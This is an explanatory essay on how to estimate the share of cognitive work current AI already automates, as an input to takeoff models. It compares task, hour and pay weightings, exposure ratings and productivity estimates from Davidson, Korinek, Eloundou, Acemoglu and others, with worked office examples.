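# Estimating the share of cognitive work current AI already automates

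## Why models of AI takeoff need an estimate of the present

AI takeoff here means the transition from AI that does little of the world's cognitive work to AI that does nearly all of it. Cognitive work is anything a person could in principle do remotely or with the mind alone. It includes all of an accountant's job and a fair part of a plumber's, such as looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it. Some writers use "takeoff" only for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

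Most of the modelling concerns how long takeoff will last. There would be almost no time to respond to warning signs if it took a few months, but a great deal if it took several decades. To estimate the length, a modeller draws an automation curve, which plots the share of cognitive work that AI can do, or does, against time or some measure of AI capability. The curve ends at 100 percent by definition, but today's value, where it starts, has to come from evidence, and the available evidence gives values that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

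### The economy as a collection of tasks

Measuring a share of work requires a unit, and economists who study automation mostly count tasks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues trace the formal version of this approach to a 1998 model by Zeira, and the practice of describing occupations by their tasks to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane. In this view, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a new technology changes the cost or speed of some but not others.

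The approach is useful because jobs can change a lot while keeping the same titles. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2003 paper on computers, which found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. This shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed most of it.

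A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one performance of it, such as reviewing one contract. Korinek and colleagues build their model on instances because AI is used for some instances of a task but not others. For example, some contracts get an AI review while others do not. The share of tasks in which AI is used at all can therefore be ten times the share of instances in which it is used.

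Counting tasks also requires a list of them, and nearly everyone uses O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors and updates every quarter. The current release, 31.0, covers 1,016 occupations and contains 18,838 task statements. The tasks listed for massage therapists, for example, include giving massages, developing treatment plans, keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. The database also includes ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency in its occupation.

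The occupational task data do not record how long each task takes, so a researcher estimating the share of work must choose how to weight the tasks, and the choice can change the answer severalfold. One common scheme counts an occupation's core tasks fully and its supplemental tasks at half. Under that scheme, language models could help with 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead estimated working time by combining the frequency ratings with a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. They estimated that the same tasks take up 16 percent of the therapist's hours. Across the economy, weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed. The durations are estimates too, though the researchers collected data from workers in several occupations as a check. The lower figure for the therapist is plausible because paperwork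 accounts for many of the listed tasks but takes few hours of the week.

### From 20 percent to 100 percent

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the task view to forecast takeoff. Davidson asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate 100 percent.

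The weights come from pay. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives task $T$ the weight

$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i \text{pay that person } i \text{ earns while doing } T}{\sum_i \text{pay that person } i \text{ earns}}$$

so an hour of a surgeon's thinking counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the yardstick still while AI changes what people get paid for. The price is that kinds of work invented since then do not count.

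AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change the workflows needed for AI to perform it in practice, and could finish those changes within one year if they made this a priority. This standard requires more than a demonstration but less than actual deployment. For example, contract review would not count if a law firm first had to spend three years rebuilding its document systems. It would count if the changes took four months and the savings covered their cost, even if no firm had started making them.

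Automating a task requires AI that can perform it and enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing it. The second requirement was rarely the constraint in Davidson's simulations.

He called the choice of 20 percent as a starting point fairly arbitrary. Five percent seemed too low, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50 percent seemed too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

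The calculation divides distance by speed. Distance is measured in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform 20 percent of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. A rough calculation that counts only human investment has the gap closing at about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years. In his fuller simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adding bottlenecks lengthened this to twelve years, and letting AI speed up its own development then shortened it to five. When he ran the model 10,000 times with varying inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under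 ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

All of that describes capability takeoff, or how fast AI's abilities grow. Impact takeoff is how fast AI changes the world, and the *Takeoff speeds report* measures it by economic growth, for example as the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5 to 20 percent. Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. It would be slower if regulation or caution kept capable systems out of the economy for decades. It could be faster if delays in adoption shrank as the systems improved, so that the impact arrived late and all at once. Davidson mostly expected impact takeoff to be slower, and he trusted his capability forecasts more because they rely on fewer assumptions about how organisations behave.

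He also conceded that capability in this sense is much harder to measure, and that the concept might turn out to be an artefact of a growth model. This makes the starting point hard to estimate. AI sales, AI use and job losses can be observed, but they belong to the impact curve. The model uses the capability curve, which has to be inferred from ratings and tests.

### What the starting point does to a forecast

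Most simply, the estimate shows how much automation is still to come. If AI can readily automate 1 percent of cognitive tasks today, takeoff in Davidson's sense has not begun, and the three years will start only after some unknown length of time. If the figure is 25 percent, they have already started.

An estimate of the present also constrains the model's other inputs. Judging from the size of the AI market, Davidson estimated that the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of the economy. In the 10,000 runs, he then redrew any set of inputs implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. He did not redraw the computation needed to train AI that can do everything, because its distribution already allowed for the present. Redrawing the other inputs cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3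 and shortened the median takeoff from about five years to about four, before other adjustments. Someone rerunning the model in late 2026 would first have to decide whether 1 percent is still the right cutoff.

Takeoff models also need to account for what AI already contributes. When AI takes over a fraction $x$ of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises to at least $1/(1-x)$ times its old level. If AI labour on the automated tasks becomes very plentiful, output can rise further, until the tasks that still need people limit it. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that limit, output can reach at most $1/(1-x)^3$ times its old level.

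| Share of tasks automated | Output, at least | Output, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 40 percent | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times |

The same arithmetic applies to research, where automating half the tasks would at least double the yearly rate of progress for a while. Faster research brings the next round of automation sooner, and higher output funds more of it. In a model that starts at 1 percent automation, early progress therefore comes almost entirely from human effort, whereas in one that starts at 40 percent, progress accelerates from the first year. Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, after which spending on chips and research grows faster. In a model that starts above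 6 percent, that change in spending would already have happened.

The table also provides a quick check on high estimates. If AI were doing 40 percent of all tasks, and people had moved on to the others, output would be at least two thirds higher than without AI. No country's accounts show such an increase. An estimate of 40 percent could therefore describe the share of tasks AI is able to do, but it can hardly be the share AI does now.

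One point gives the height of a curve and says nothing about its slope. For that a model needs a second point, and Korinek and colleagues show plainly how the two interact. They let the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects follow an S-shaped path,

$$m_t = \frac{\bar m}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_m)}}$$

where $\bar m$ is the ceiling, $t_m$ the date at which the curve is halfway up, and $\kappa$ the steepness. The ceiling is 62.4 percent, the share of American employment in cognitive occupations. The curve passes through 14 percent in mid-2026, and at the start of 2030 it reaches 20, 30 or 50 percent, depending on the scenario. Those two points and the ceiling determine everything else. In the middle scenario $\kappa$ works out at about 0.33 a year.

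Now suppose the true figure for mid-2026 is 28 percent. If the steepness stays the same, every later milestone comes about three years sooner. If the modeller instead keeps the 30 percent figure for 2030, the curve becomes almost flat, with a steepness of about 0.04. A higher estimate of the present can therefore imply a faster or slower takeoff, depending on whether the modeller keeps the steepness or the 2030 figure.

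### AI research needs its own starting point

The models discussed so far cover the whole economy. *GATE*, from the research group Epoch AI (2025), does too. It converts effective compute into the fraction of tasks AI can automate, converts that fraction into output, and feeds part of the output back into AI investment. The starting point for such models has to be an average over nurses, lawyers, sales staff and everyone else.

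Work on AI is a tiny and unusual part of that average. It involves a lot of programming, and its automation may be much further along. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each with its own level of automation. Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest, so when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it might already have automated 40 percent of research tasks.

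Later work distinguishes more sharply between the automation of AI research and the automation of other work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, and growth became explosive within six years. No single figure for the share of work automated could describe that economy. Automation is already uneven. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, while very few other kinds of work are automated to that extent.

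How much this matters for the wider economy is disputed. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, automated research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. But the model leaves out some of the feedback from research to further automation, and they think the result is probably a lower bound. A modeller who accepts the result needs a starting point only for the economy. If the missing feedback is included, the starting point for AI research may matter more than the one for the economy.

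### From 1 percent to over 40

Korinek and colleagues use inputs that span the whole range of estimates for the economy. Their 14 percent figure for mid-2026 comes from records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for at work. Based on a US Census Bureau survey of firms, they assume that people use AI in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent of the economy's work done with AI, including work where AI only helps a person. As a guide to 2030, they use ratings of what AI could do, which run up to about half of all tasks. A modeller who used that upper figure for today would start roughly where their most extreme scenario is in 2030.

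## What "share of work automated" can mean

The estimate of about half, at the top of that range, covers tasks AI could do, while the 1.4 percent at the bottom covers work people do with AI. Writers also use "share of work automated" for the work AI does by itself and for the hours of human work it saves. In one office in one week, the largest of these figures can be five times the smallest.

The feasible share is the share of work that current AI could do to a professional standard, whether or not anyone uses it. The share done with AI covers only the instances in which people do use it. That includes augmentation, where a person still does the task, only faster or better. The automated share leaves augmentation out and covers only what AI carries out itself:

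$$\text{automated share} = \sum_i w_i \, f_i \, d_i \, g_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and the weights add up to 1. The feasibility term $f_i$ is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it cannot. The diffusion share $d_i$ is the fraction of the task's instances that people do with AI, and the delegation share $g_i$ is the fraction of those that AI carries out itself. Dropping $g_i$ from the formula gives the share of work done with AI, and dropping $d_i$ as well gives the feasible share. Korinek and colleagues use much the same structure but call the delegation share the "automation share", which is easy to confuse with the result of the whole formula.

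### One hundred hours of office work

In an invented office, the staff work a total of 100 hours a week. AI can do the drafting and the data entry but not the analysis or the coordination. The staff use AI for 20 percent of the drafting and half of the data entry. They delegate half of that drafting and all of that data entry to it.

| Task | Hours | Hours AI could do | Hours done with AI | Hours AI does itself |
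|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Analysis | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordination | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data entry | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 13 | 9 |

So the feasible share is 50 percent, the share done with AI is 13 percent and the automated share is 9 percent.

The hours saved also depend on how much faster people work with AI's help and how long they spend instructing and checking it. Suppose the four hours of drafting that people do with AI's help now take two, and the nine delegated hours need one hour of instructions and checks. The office then saves ten hours, slightly more than the automated share. If the instructions and checks took five hours, it would save six.

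A researcher who has only averages can multiply them, provided each is weighted by the hours that the previous factor leaves. Of the 50 hours AI could do, the staff use it for 13, or 26 percent, and they delegate 9 of those 13, or 69 percent. Multiplying 50, 26 and 69 percent gives 9 percent again. The unweighted averages across the two tasks, 35 percent for diffusion and 75 percent for delegation, give 13 percent instead, nearly one and a half times the true figure. This error can arise in real estimates because the factors usually come from different sources. The 1.4 percent estimate, for example, combines records of Claude use with a survey of firms.

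Which share to use depends on the model's purpose. Davidson's capability curve requires the feasible share. Korinek and colleagues need only the share done with AI and the average cost saving on it to work out productivity, because a given saving raises productivity equally whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Delegation does affect who gets the money. When AI does an instance of a task by itself, everything the employer used to pay a worker for it goes to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper.

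The feasibility term is the least realistic part of the formula, because AI can often do a task only after someone has built software to connect the AI to a company's files. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) follow earlier researchers in giving such tasks half credit, and they point out that no data can settle the right amount. If the office's drafting needed software of this kind, its feasible share would be 50 percent with full credit, 30 percent with half and 10 percent with none. They also measure something slightly different from feasibility, calling a task exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. They warn that an occupation's exposure is not the share of it that AI will automate.

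Davidson's "readily" standard avoids partial credit because a task either meets it or does not. In the notes to his Open Philanthropy report, he mentions that whether AI can do one task may depend on whether AI already does the tasks around it, which his model ignores. For example, filing an invoice is easier for an AI system that also wrote it. Scoring each task separately as zero or one cannot represent this dependence.

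### All work, office work or remote work

The widest denominator is all paid work. A narrower one is work in cognitive occupations, which Korinek and colleagues define as 12 of the 22 major groups in the US occupational classification, covering management, professional, sales and office jobs. The set of jobs that people can do entirely from home is narrower still. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) puts 37 percent of American jobs in that set.

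This choice can matter as much as the choice between the four shares. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, at the start of 2030, AI affects 30 percent of all tasks, people use it for 12 percent of all instances, and it carries out 9 percent by itself. As shares of cognitive work, which is 62.4 percent of the total by employment, these figures are 48, 19 and 14 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion piece for general readers, describes this as a scenario in which AI is capable of doing half of all knowledge work, but someone else could fairly call it 9 percent automation by counting only what AI carries out by itself, as a share of all work.

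Classifying whole occupations as cognitive or not is convenient because employment and pay statistics are reported by occupation, but it misclassifies some work. Registered nurses are in the cognitive group and nursing assistants are not, so bathing a patient counts as cognitive work only when a registered nurse does it. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak does not count. Davidson's definition does count it, which fits the purpose of a takeoff model better, but that definition is much harder to apply because a plumber's pay covers thinking and manual work together.

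Measuring automation by remote jobs has the opposite fault of excluding too much. The 37 percent leaves out anyone who has to be on site for an hour a day, even if they could do the other seven hours of work at home. The automated share of remote jobs could therefore be high while the share of all cognitive work is much lower, so a modeller should not put the remote-job figure on a curve that ends with all cognitive work.

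### Tasks, hours or pay

The 37 percent of American jobs that Dingel and Neiman identified pay more on average than the rest, so they account for 46 percent of wages. Both figures cover the same jobs, but the first counts every job equally and the second weights each job by its pay.

Suppose the invented office pays $40 an hour for drafting, $60 for analysis and coordination, and $20 for data entry. The weekly wage bill is $4,800. AI could do $1,800 worth of that work. People use it for $420 worth, and it carries out $260 worth by itself.

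| Weight | Feasible | Done with AI | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 percent | 17.5 percent | 15 percent |
| Hours | 50 percent | 13 percent | 9 percent |
| Pay | 37.5 percent | 8.75 percent | 5.4 percent |

Most of the difference in the last column comes from data entry, which is one task in four but accounts for a tenth of the hours and about 4 percent of the pay. Weighting by pay lowers the figures here because AI does the lower-paid work. It can also raise them if AI is better at work that pays well, as with remote jobs.

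Counting tasks is the easiest method but the hardest to defend, because it ignores how long each task takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count 37 percent of an actuary's tasks as highly exposed to AI, but estimate that those tasks take up 89 percent of the actuary's time. The task list includes testifying before public agencies, which AI cannot do, but actuaries seldom testify and spend much of the week calculating premiums. For forest and conservation workers, weighting by time lowers exposure from 29 percent to about 4 percent, because they spend much less time tallying trees than cutting them. Across occupations, weighting by time usually lowered exposure, but it raised exposure for the occupations that were already the most exposed.

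Surveys of workers do not solve the problem. In O*NET's importance ratings, barbers rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair highly, but they spend far longer cutting hair. Counting how often tasks are done does not solve it either, because answering a phone call or running a data analysis counts as one instance, however long it takes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues converted the language model's judgements of which tasks take longer into hours by requiring each occupation's task times, multiplied by their frequencies, to add up to a seven-hour day. In five occupations, the resulting order agreed with the workers' collective ranking about as well as individual workers did. Other solutions also met the conditions, and for an average occupation, the most different one they found differed from the published one by about 1.5 hours a day.

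Hours within a job are only one possible basis for weights. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) covers the UK Civil Service and bases its weights on the order of duties in a job advert, the number of posts the advert stands for, and pay. For one vacancy, exposure rose only slightly, from 0.433 with equal weights for every duty to 0.493 with weights that halved from each duty to the next. The number of posts mattered more. Two reasonable ways of matching adverts to official totals had the vacancy standing for 1.03 or 1.45 full-time jobs, which changes how much its score counts in the total but not the score itself.

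Pay in a fixed year is probably the best weight for a takeoff model, because pay roughly reflects what work contributes to output. Weighting by pay also lets shares be converted into dollar values. Davidson estimated that workers receive about half of a world output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks should add about $0.5 trillion a year, and 20 percent about $10 trillion. He thought $10 trillion was a bit high because many tasks include some physical labour, though AI would probably also produce more than the people it replaced. Hours are the better weight for estimating how many people will need other work.

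### When AI does more of a task than people ever did

Suppose a company's staff work 1,000 hours a year at $60 an hour and spend 100 of those hours reviewing 100 contracts. AI takes over all the reviews at 60 cents each. The company then has the AI review 1,000 contracts, including small ones that managers used to sign unread. Staff still do the other 900 hours of work.

Reviews made up 10 percent of what the company paid for work before AI, so by that measure AI has automated 10 percent. Measured by the hours people would need to do everything the company now does, AI's share is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53 percent. Measured by current spending, it is $600 out of $54,600, or 1 percent.

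Measures based on current spending generally give low figures like this one. Korinek and colleagues assume that a task's volume rises only about half as fast, in proportional terms, as its cost falls. For volume to grow tenfold, cost has to fall to a hundredth, as it does here, and total spending on the task then drops to a tenth. Davidson likewise expected automated tasks to take a shrinking fraction of GDP. The more thoroughly AI automates a task, the smaller the task's share of current spending. The 10 percent avoids both distortions because its denominator is the work people did before AI. The extra reviews may be valuable, but a model should count them as output.

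Some of the new volume will be work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as taking minutes of every casual meeting. Pre-AI weights exclude this work, which is right for measuring how much human work AI has taken over. A count of all work, human and machine, can badly overstate that amount. If AI systems did 24 times as much work as people do now, and all of it was new, people would be doing only 4 percent of the total even though AI had taken over none of their tasks.

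### Drafts that need checking

Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to draft a contract. With AI, the draft takes a minute, and the lawyer spends three hours checking it line by line. AI did all the work if we count drafts, but it saved only a quarter of the time. Korinek and colleagues would call this augmentation, because they treat an instance as automated only if AI performs it outright. The saving also falls short of the 50% that Mouchel and colleagues require for exposure.

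How much work AI has automated also depends on why the lawyer checks its draft. If a senior lawyer would spend the same three hours checking a junior colleague's draft, checking was always a separate task, and AI has taken over all four hours of the junior's work. If the lawyer checks every line because AI invents clauses, its drafts do not meet a professional standard, and the task should not count as feasible. Records of who typed what would look the same in both cases. If the checking took five hours, the lawyer would lose time by using AI, but a count of drafts would still record the task as fully automated.

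### The typewriter and the base year

Machines took over cognitive work long before language models existed. In the blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggested that people may have since automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. That automation used methods that fall far short of automating everything.

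The typewriter shows how such a figure could build up. Suppose record-keeping was a third of American cognitive work in 1900, and the spread of typewriters made it 1.5 percent faster that year. Typewriters would then have saved about 0.5 percent of all cognitive hours. Suppose also that adding machines, filing cabinets and everything else saved another 0.5 percent, and that inventions kept saving 1 percent of the remaining hours each year. By 2020, people could have done the cognitive work of 1900 in 30 percent of the hours. Anyone counting from 1900 could then report that 70 percent of cognitive work was automated before language models had contributed anything.

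Strictly, the typewriter automated very little. A typist still does the typing, so the typewriter augments the work and belongs under hours saved. A spreadsheet does the sums in a budget by itself, so that work would belong in the automated share if the count started before spreadsheets came into use.

A recent base year excludes both. Korinek and colleagues chose 2024, which they regard as the last year before the use of large language models spread, and they weight each task by its share of what employers paid people that year. Nobody was paid in 2024 to do the payroll sums that software took over decades ago, so those sums have zero weight. If a company now replaces its old payroll software with AI, the automated share does not change. However, 2024 is slightly late. Some people were already using chatbots at work, so the measure also excludes whatever AI had taken over by then. Davidson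 avoids this problem by using 2020 as the base year.

A modeller has to take the weights from one year and keep them fixed. If the weights were updated every year, each task would drop out soon after AI took it over. In the invented office, the nine automated hours would disappear from both the numerator and the denominator, and the automated share would return to zero. The measured share could never reach 100 percent, no matter how much of the work AI did.

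### Tasks that did not exist before

Some of the new work that fixed weights leave out exists only because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse who may soon have to check how well an AI system triages patients or review a care plan it proposes, tasks that nobody was paid to do in 2020.

Korinek and colleagues handle this with a separate number, the amount of new human work that appears for each unit AI automates. If that number were one half, the nine automated hours in the office would create 4.5 hours of new work, leaving people with 95.5 hours instead of 91. The automated share would still be 9 percent. They cite estimates by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. At the earlier rate, the automated share could rise for decades without reducing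 the amount of work for people.

New tasks also affect the end of the curve. Davidson's endpoint is AI that could replace all human cognitive output, which would include work invented since 2020. A curve with 2020 weights could reach 100 percent before that endpoint if people were still better than AI at some newer tasks.

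## Ratings of which tasks AI could do

Nobody has tested AI on the more than 18,000 tasks needed to measure the feasibility term for the whole economy, so researchers have people or language models read each O*NET task description and judge whether AI could do the task or speed it up. They convert each judgement to a number, usually 0, 0.5 or 1, and take a weighted average to get a score for an occupation or for all work. The estimates near the top of the range come from this method.

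### The 2023 ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI. They gave each task one of three labels:

- No exposure (E0): a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- Direct exposure (E1): with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a person could do the task in half the time or less at equal quality.
- Exposure with added software (E2): a chatbot alone would not save that much time, but software that someone could build on top of the model would.

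Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated 2,087 general work activities, and the researchers applied those labels to the tasks that O*NET links to each activity. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 task descriptions directly.

The labels add up to three different totals, depending on how much credit goes to software that does not exist yet:

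$$\alpha = E1 \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2 \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

| Measure | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| α, no credit | 15 percent | 14 percent |
| β, half credit | 31 percent | 35 percent |
| ζ, full credit | 47 percent | 56 percent |

The "about half of all tasks" that people often cite from this study is mostly a judgement about software that nobody had built in 2023. The credit given for such software matters even more when counting workers. The share of American workers with over half their tasks exposed was 3 percent under α, 19 percent under β and 49 percent under ζ. Another version of the paper, also titled *GPTs are GPTs*, puts 1.8 percent of jobs above that threshold with language models alone and just over 46 percent with added software. The best-known figure, that 80 percent of workers could see at least 10 percent of their tasks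 affected, uses β. It is a poor measure of the share of work exposed, because someone with a tenth of their tasks exposed counts as much as someone with all of them exposed.

Newer ratings depend less on this credit. Mouchel and colleagues had seven current open-weight models rate every task again, assuming AI that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The models put 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the group that needs added software or image capabilities, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4. Six of the seven also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. Giving tasks in that group full credit instead of none raises the number of American workers with scores above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million under the 2023 ratings, but only from 13.9 million to 48.7 million under the new ones.

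### Half the time is not automation

If a chatbot cuts a four-hour task to two hours, the task counts as fully exposed, although a person still does two hours of work. If every exposed task were like this one and all tasks took equally long, an α of 15 percent would mean that AI could save 7.5 percent of hours. A task that AI speeds up by 40 percent counts as not exposed. Eloundou and colleagues intended exposure to cover both augmentation and replacement, and did not try to tell them apart.

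When the researchers labelled tasks themselves, they noticed that the 50 percent threshold corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. That is some reason to treat exposure as a rough stand-in for the feasible share. But this was only an impression, and they did not check it by having workers do the tasks.

Exposed tasks may also stay partly human for economic reasons. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the firm stops once the next gain would cost more than it saves in wages. For many tasks, it is cheapest to have AI do part of the work and a person finish it, even if full automation is technically possible.

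### Rating difficulty, physical work and rules separately

A single exposure label hides the reason why AI can or cannot help. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) tried to fix this in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 pairs of a task and an activity within it, so that diagnosing a heating system gets a separate rating from repairing it. Three language models then rated each pair from 0 to 4 on three scales:

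- Cognitive difficulty runs from work where what to do is obvious, through following a procedure, contextual judgement and expert synthesis, to original discovery.
- Deployment difficulty runs from purely digital work to fast physical work that combines movement, perception and handling.
- Regulation runs from no barrier to acts such as sworn testimony, which only a person can perform.

When the models disagreed, the researchers showed them one another's reasoning, had them rate again, and used the majority label. The researchers treat everything up to contextual judgement as work current AI can do. Contextual judgement is work where two competent people might produce different but equally good results.

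| Requirement | Share of US labour time that meets it |
|---|---|
| No more than contextual judgement | 93.7 percent |
| Also purely digital | 44.7 percent |
| Also free of professional or legal barriers to AI help | 40.2 percent |

The paper's headline figure of 40.2 percent, which is what remains after all three filters, is mostly an estimate of how much work happens on a computer. The physical filter removes about half of all labour time, and the cognitive filter removes hardly any. All purely digital work, including expert synthesis and discovery, comes to 48.9 percent. By this measure, AI can already help substantially with about 91 percent of digital work, and unlimited further progress in reasoning would add only about four points.

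The 40.2 percent estimate also depends heavily on where the cognitive cutoff is set. If AI could handle only work that follows a procedure, the figure would be 16.2 percent. The paper is inconsistent about which applies today. The text treats contextual judgement as already within reach, but a timeline marks only the 16.2 percent as "now" and puts the 40.2 percent about a year away, which from March 2026 would be early 2027. The three models also disagreed most often about this boundary, on 18 percent of all pairs. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider that disagreement harmless because AI can help with both kinds of work, but it matters for a model of takeoff because the cutoff changes the result by a factor of 2.5.

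The paper also does not measure replacement. As in 2023, the raters judged what it would take for AI to halve a worker's time. Regulation removes only 4.5 points partly because a rule counts as a barrier only if it stops a licensed professional from using AI as an aid. A doctor who uses AI to help interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis, so the licensing rule does not count. It would count if AI had to do the work without the doctor. The 40.2 percent is better read as an upper limit on the feasible share of digital work than as an estimate of it.

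*The Iceberg Index* (2025), from a project at MIT, estimates the percentage of each occupation's wage value that AI can technically perform. It uses skills and pay instead of tasks and hours, weighting each skill by its importance, its prevalence and how automatable it is. Weighting by pay suits a takeoff model. But a skill counts as automatable if tools exist that language models can use for the relevant tasks, even if those tools do the work badly.

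### From 20 percent exposed to under 5 percent

Exposure also leaves out cost. Acemoglu (2025) added it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He wanted to know how much AI would raise productivity over ten years, and used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. The calculation has four factors:

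$$\underbrace{0.199}_{\text{exposed}} \times \underbrace{0.23}_{\text{profitable}} \times \underbrace{0.27}_{\text{labour cost saved}} \times \underbrace{0.57}_{\text{labour's share}} \approx 0.007$$

The exposed share, 19.9 percent of GDP, comes from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Multiplying it by the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate with AI gives 4.6 percent of GDP. Applying the other two factors gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

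The 23 percent figure, which cuts the result by more than three quarters, is an estimate for computer vision, not language models. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) produced it in *Beyond AI Exposure*, and chose computer vision, where the costs of building a system are better understood. *Rethinking AI's impact*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, where one of the researchers works, describes it as the share of wages for vision tasks that AI could replace economically at the time. Acemoglu applied it to the next ten years.

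In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) objected to both steps. Keeping the 23 percent fixed for a decade means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. In Svanberg and colleagues' own scenarios, the profitable share rises to about 50 percent within ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel also thought that language models would probably improve faster than computer vision. They kept Acemoglu's formula and his figure for labour's share, and used the range of values they found in the literature for the other inputs.

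| Estimate | Exposed | Profitable | Both | Labour cost saved | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9 percent | 23 percent | 4.6 percent | 27 percent | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 18.5 percent | 23 percent | 4.3 percent | 27 percent | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, baseline | 60 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent | 0.68 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68 percent | 80 percent | 54 percent | 40 percent | 1.24 points |

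Their higher exposure figures come from a study that rates the abilities a job requires rather than the tasks it involves, and they assume its results carry over to shares of GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated 40 percent of labour income in 2025 using an approach close to Acemoglu's, counting a task only if AI could perform at least half its components.

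Later work on vision suggests why the 23 percent probably does not apply to digital tasks. Li and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the original one, found that a single firm would gain from automating only about 11 percent of what it pays for vision tasks. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm with the same task, because the firms split the cost of developing it, as they already do with chatbots. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga add that digital tasks do not need cameras or custom hardware. For those tasks, the extra cost of using AI is often just the price of a call to a model.

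Still, a starting estimate should account for cost in some way, because Davidson counts a task as "readily" automatable only if automating it would be profitable, and a task can be exposed to AI without meeting that standard. The share of work that is both exposed and currently profitable to automate is closer to the right input for his model, so Acemoglu's 4.6 percent makes more sense as a low estimate for 2024 than as a forecast for 2034.

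### How far the raters agree

In the 2023 study, people and GPT-4 labeled almost the same share of tasks as directly exposed, but largely chose different tasks. Their labels matched 80.8 percent of the time. If each had picked about 15 percent of tasks at random, their labels would still have matched about 75 percent of the time, because both would have left most tasks unmarked. The figures imply that only about 5 percent of tasks got the direct-exposure label from both, about a third of the tasks each had marked. People and GPT-4 agreed much better on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software.

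The human raters had also never done the jobs they were rating, and they often didn't know which job an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which can mean a casino cage worker handling cash or an online merchant sending confirmation emails.

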